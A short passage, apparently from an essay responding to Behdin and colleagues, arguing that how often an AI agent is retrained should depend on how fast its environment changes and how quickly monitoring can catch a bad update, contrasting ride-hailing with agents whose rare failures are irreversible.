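Behdin and colleagues count periodic retraining as a form of continual learning, so the choice is also less stark than it sounds. They object mainly to having people decide when to retrain. But that decision is a chance to test the agent, and evidence builds up while the agent is frozen. The best interval between updates depends on how fast the environment changes and how quickly monitoring would detect a bad update. Ride-hailing demand changes by the hour, and a bad match delays a rider by a few minutes, so real-time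 learning makes sense there. If an agent's worst failures are rare and irreversible, the company may need months of use to detect an increase in them. Updating such an agent every five hours would make most of that evidence out of date before the company had collected enough.
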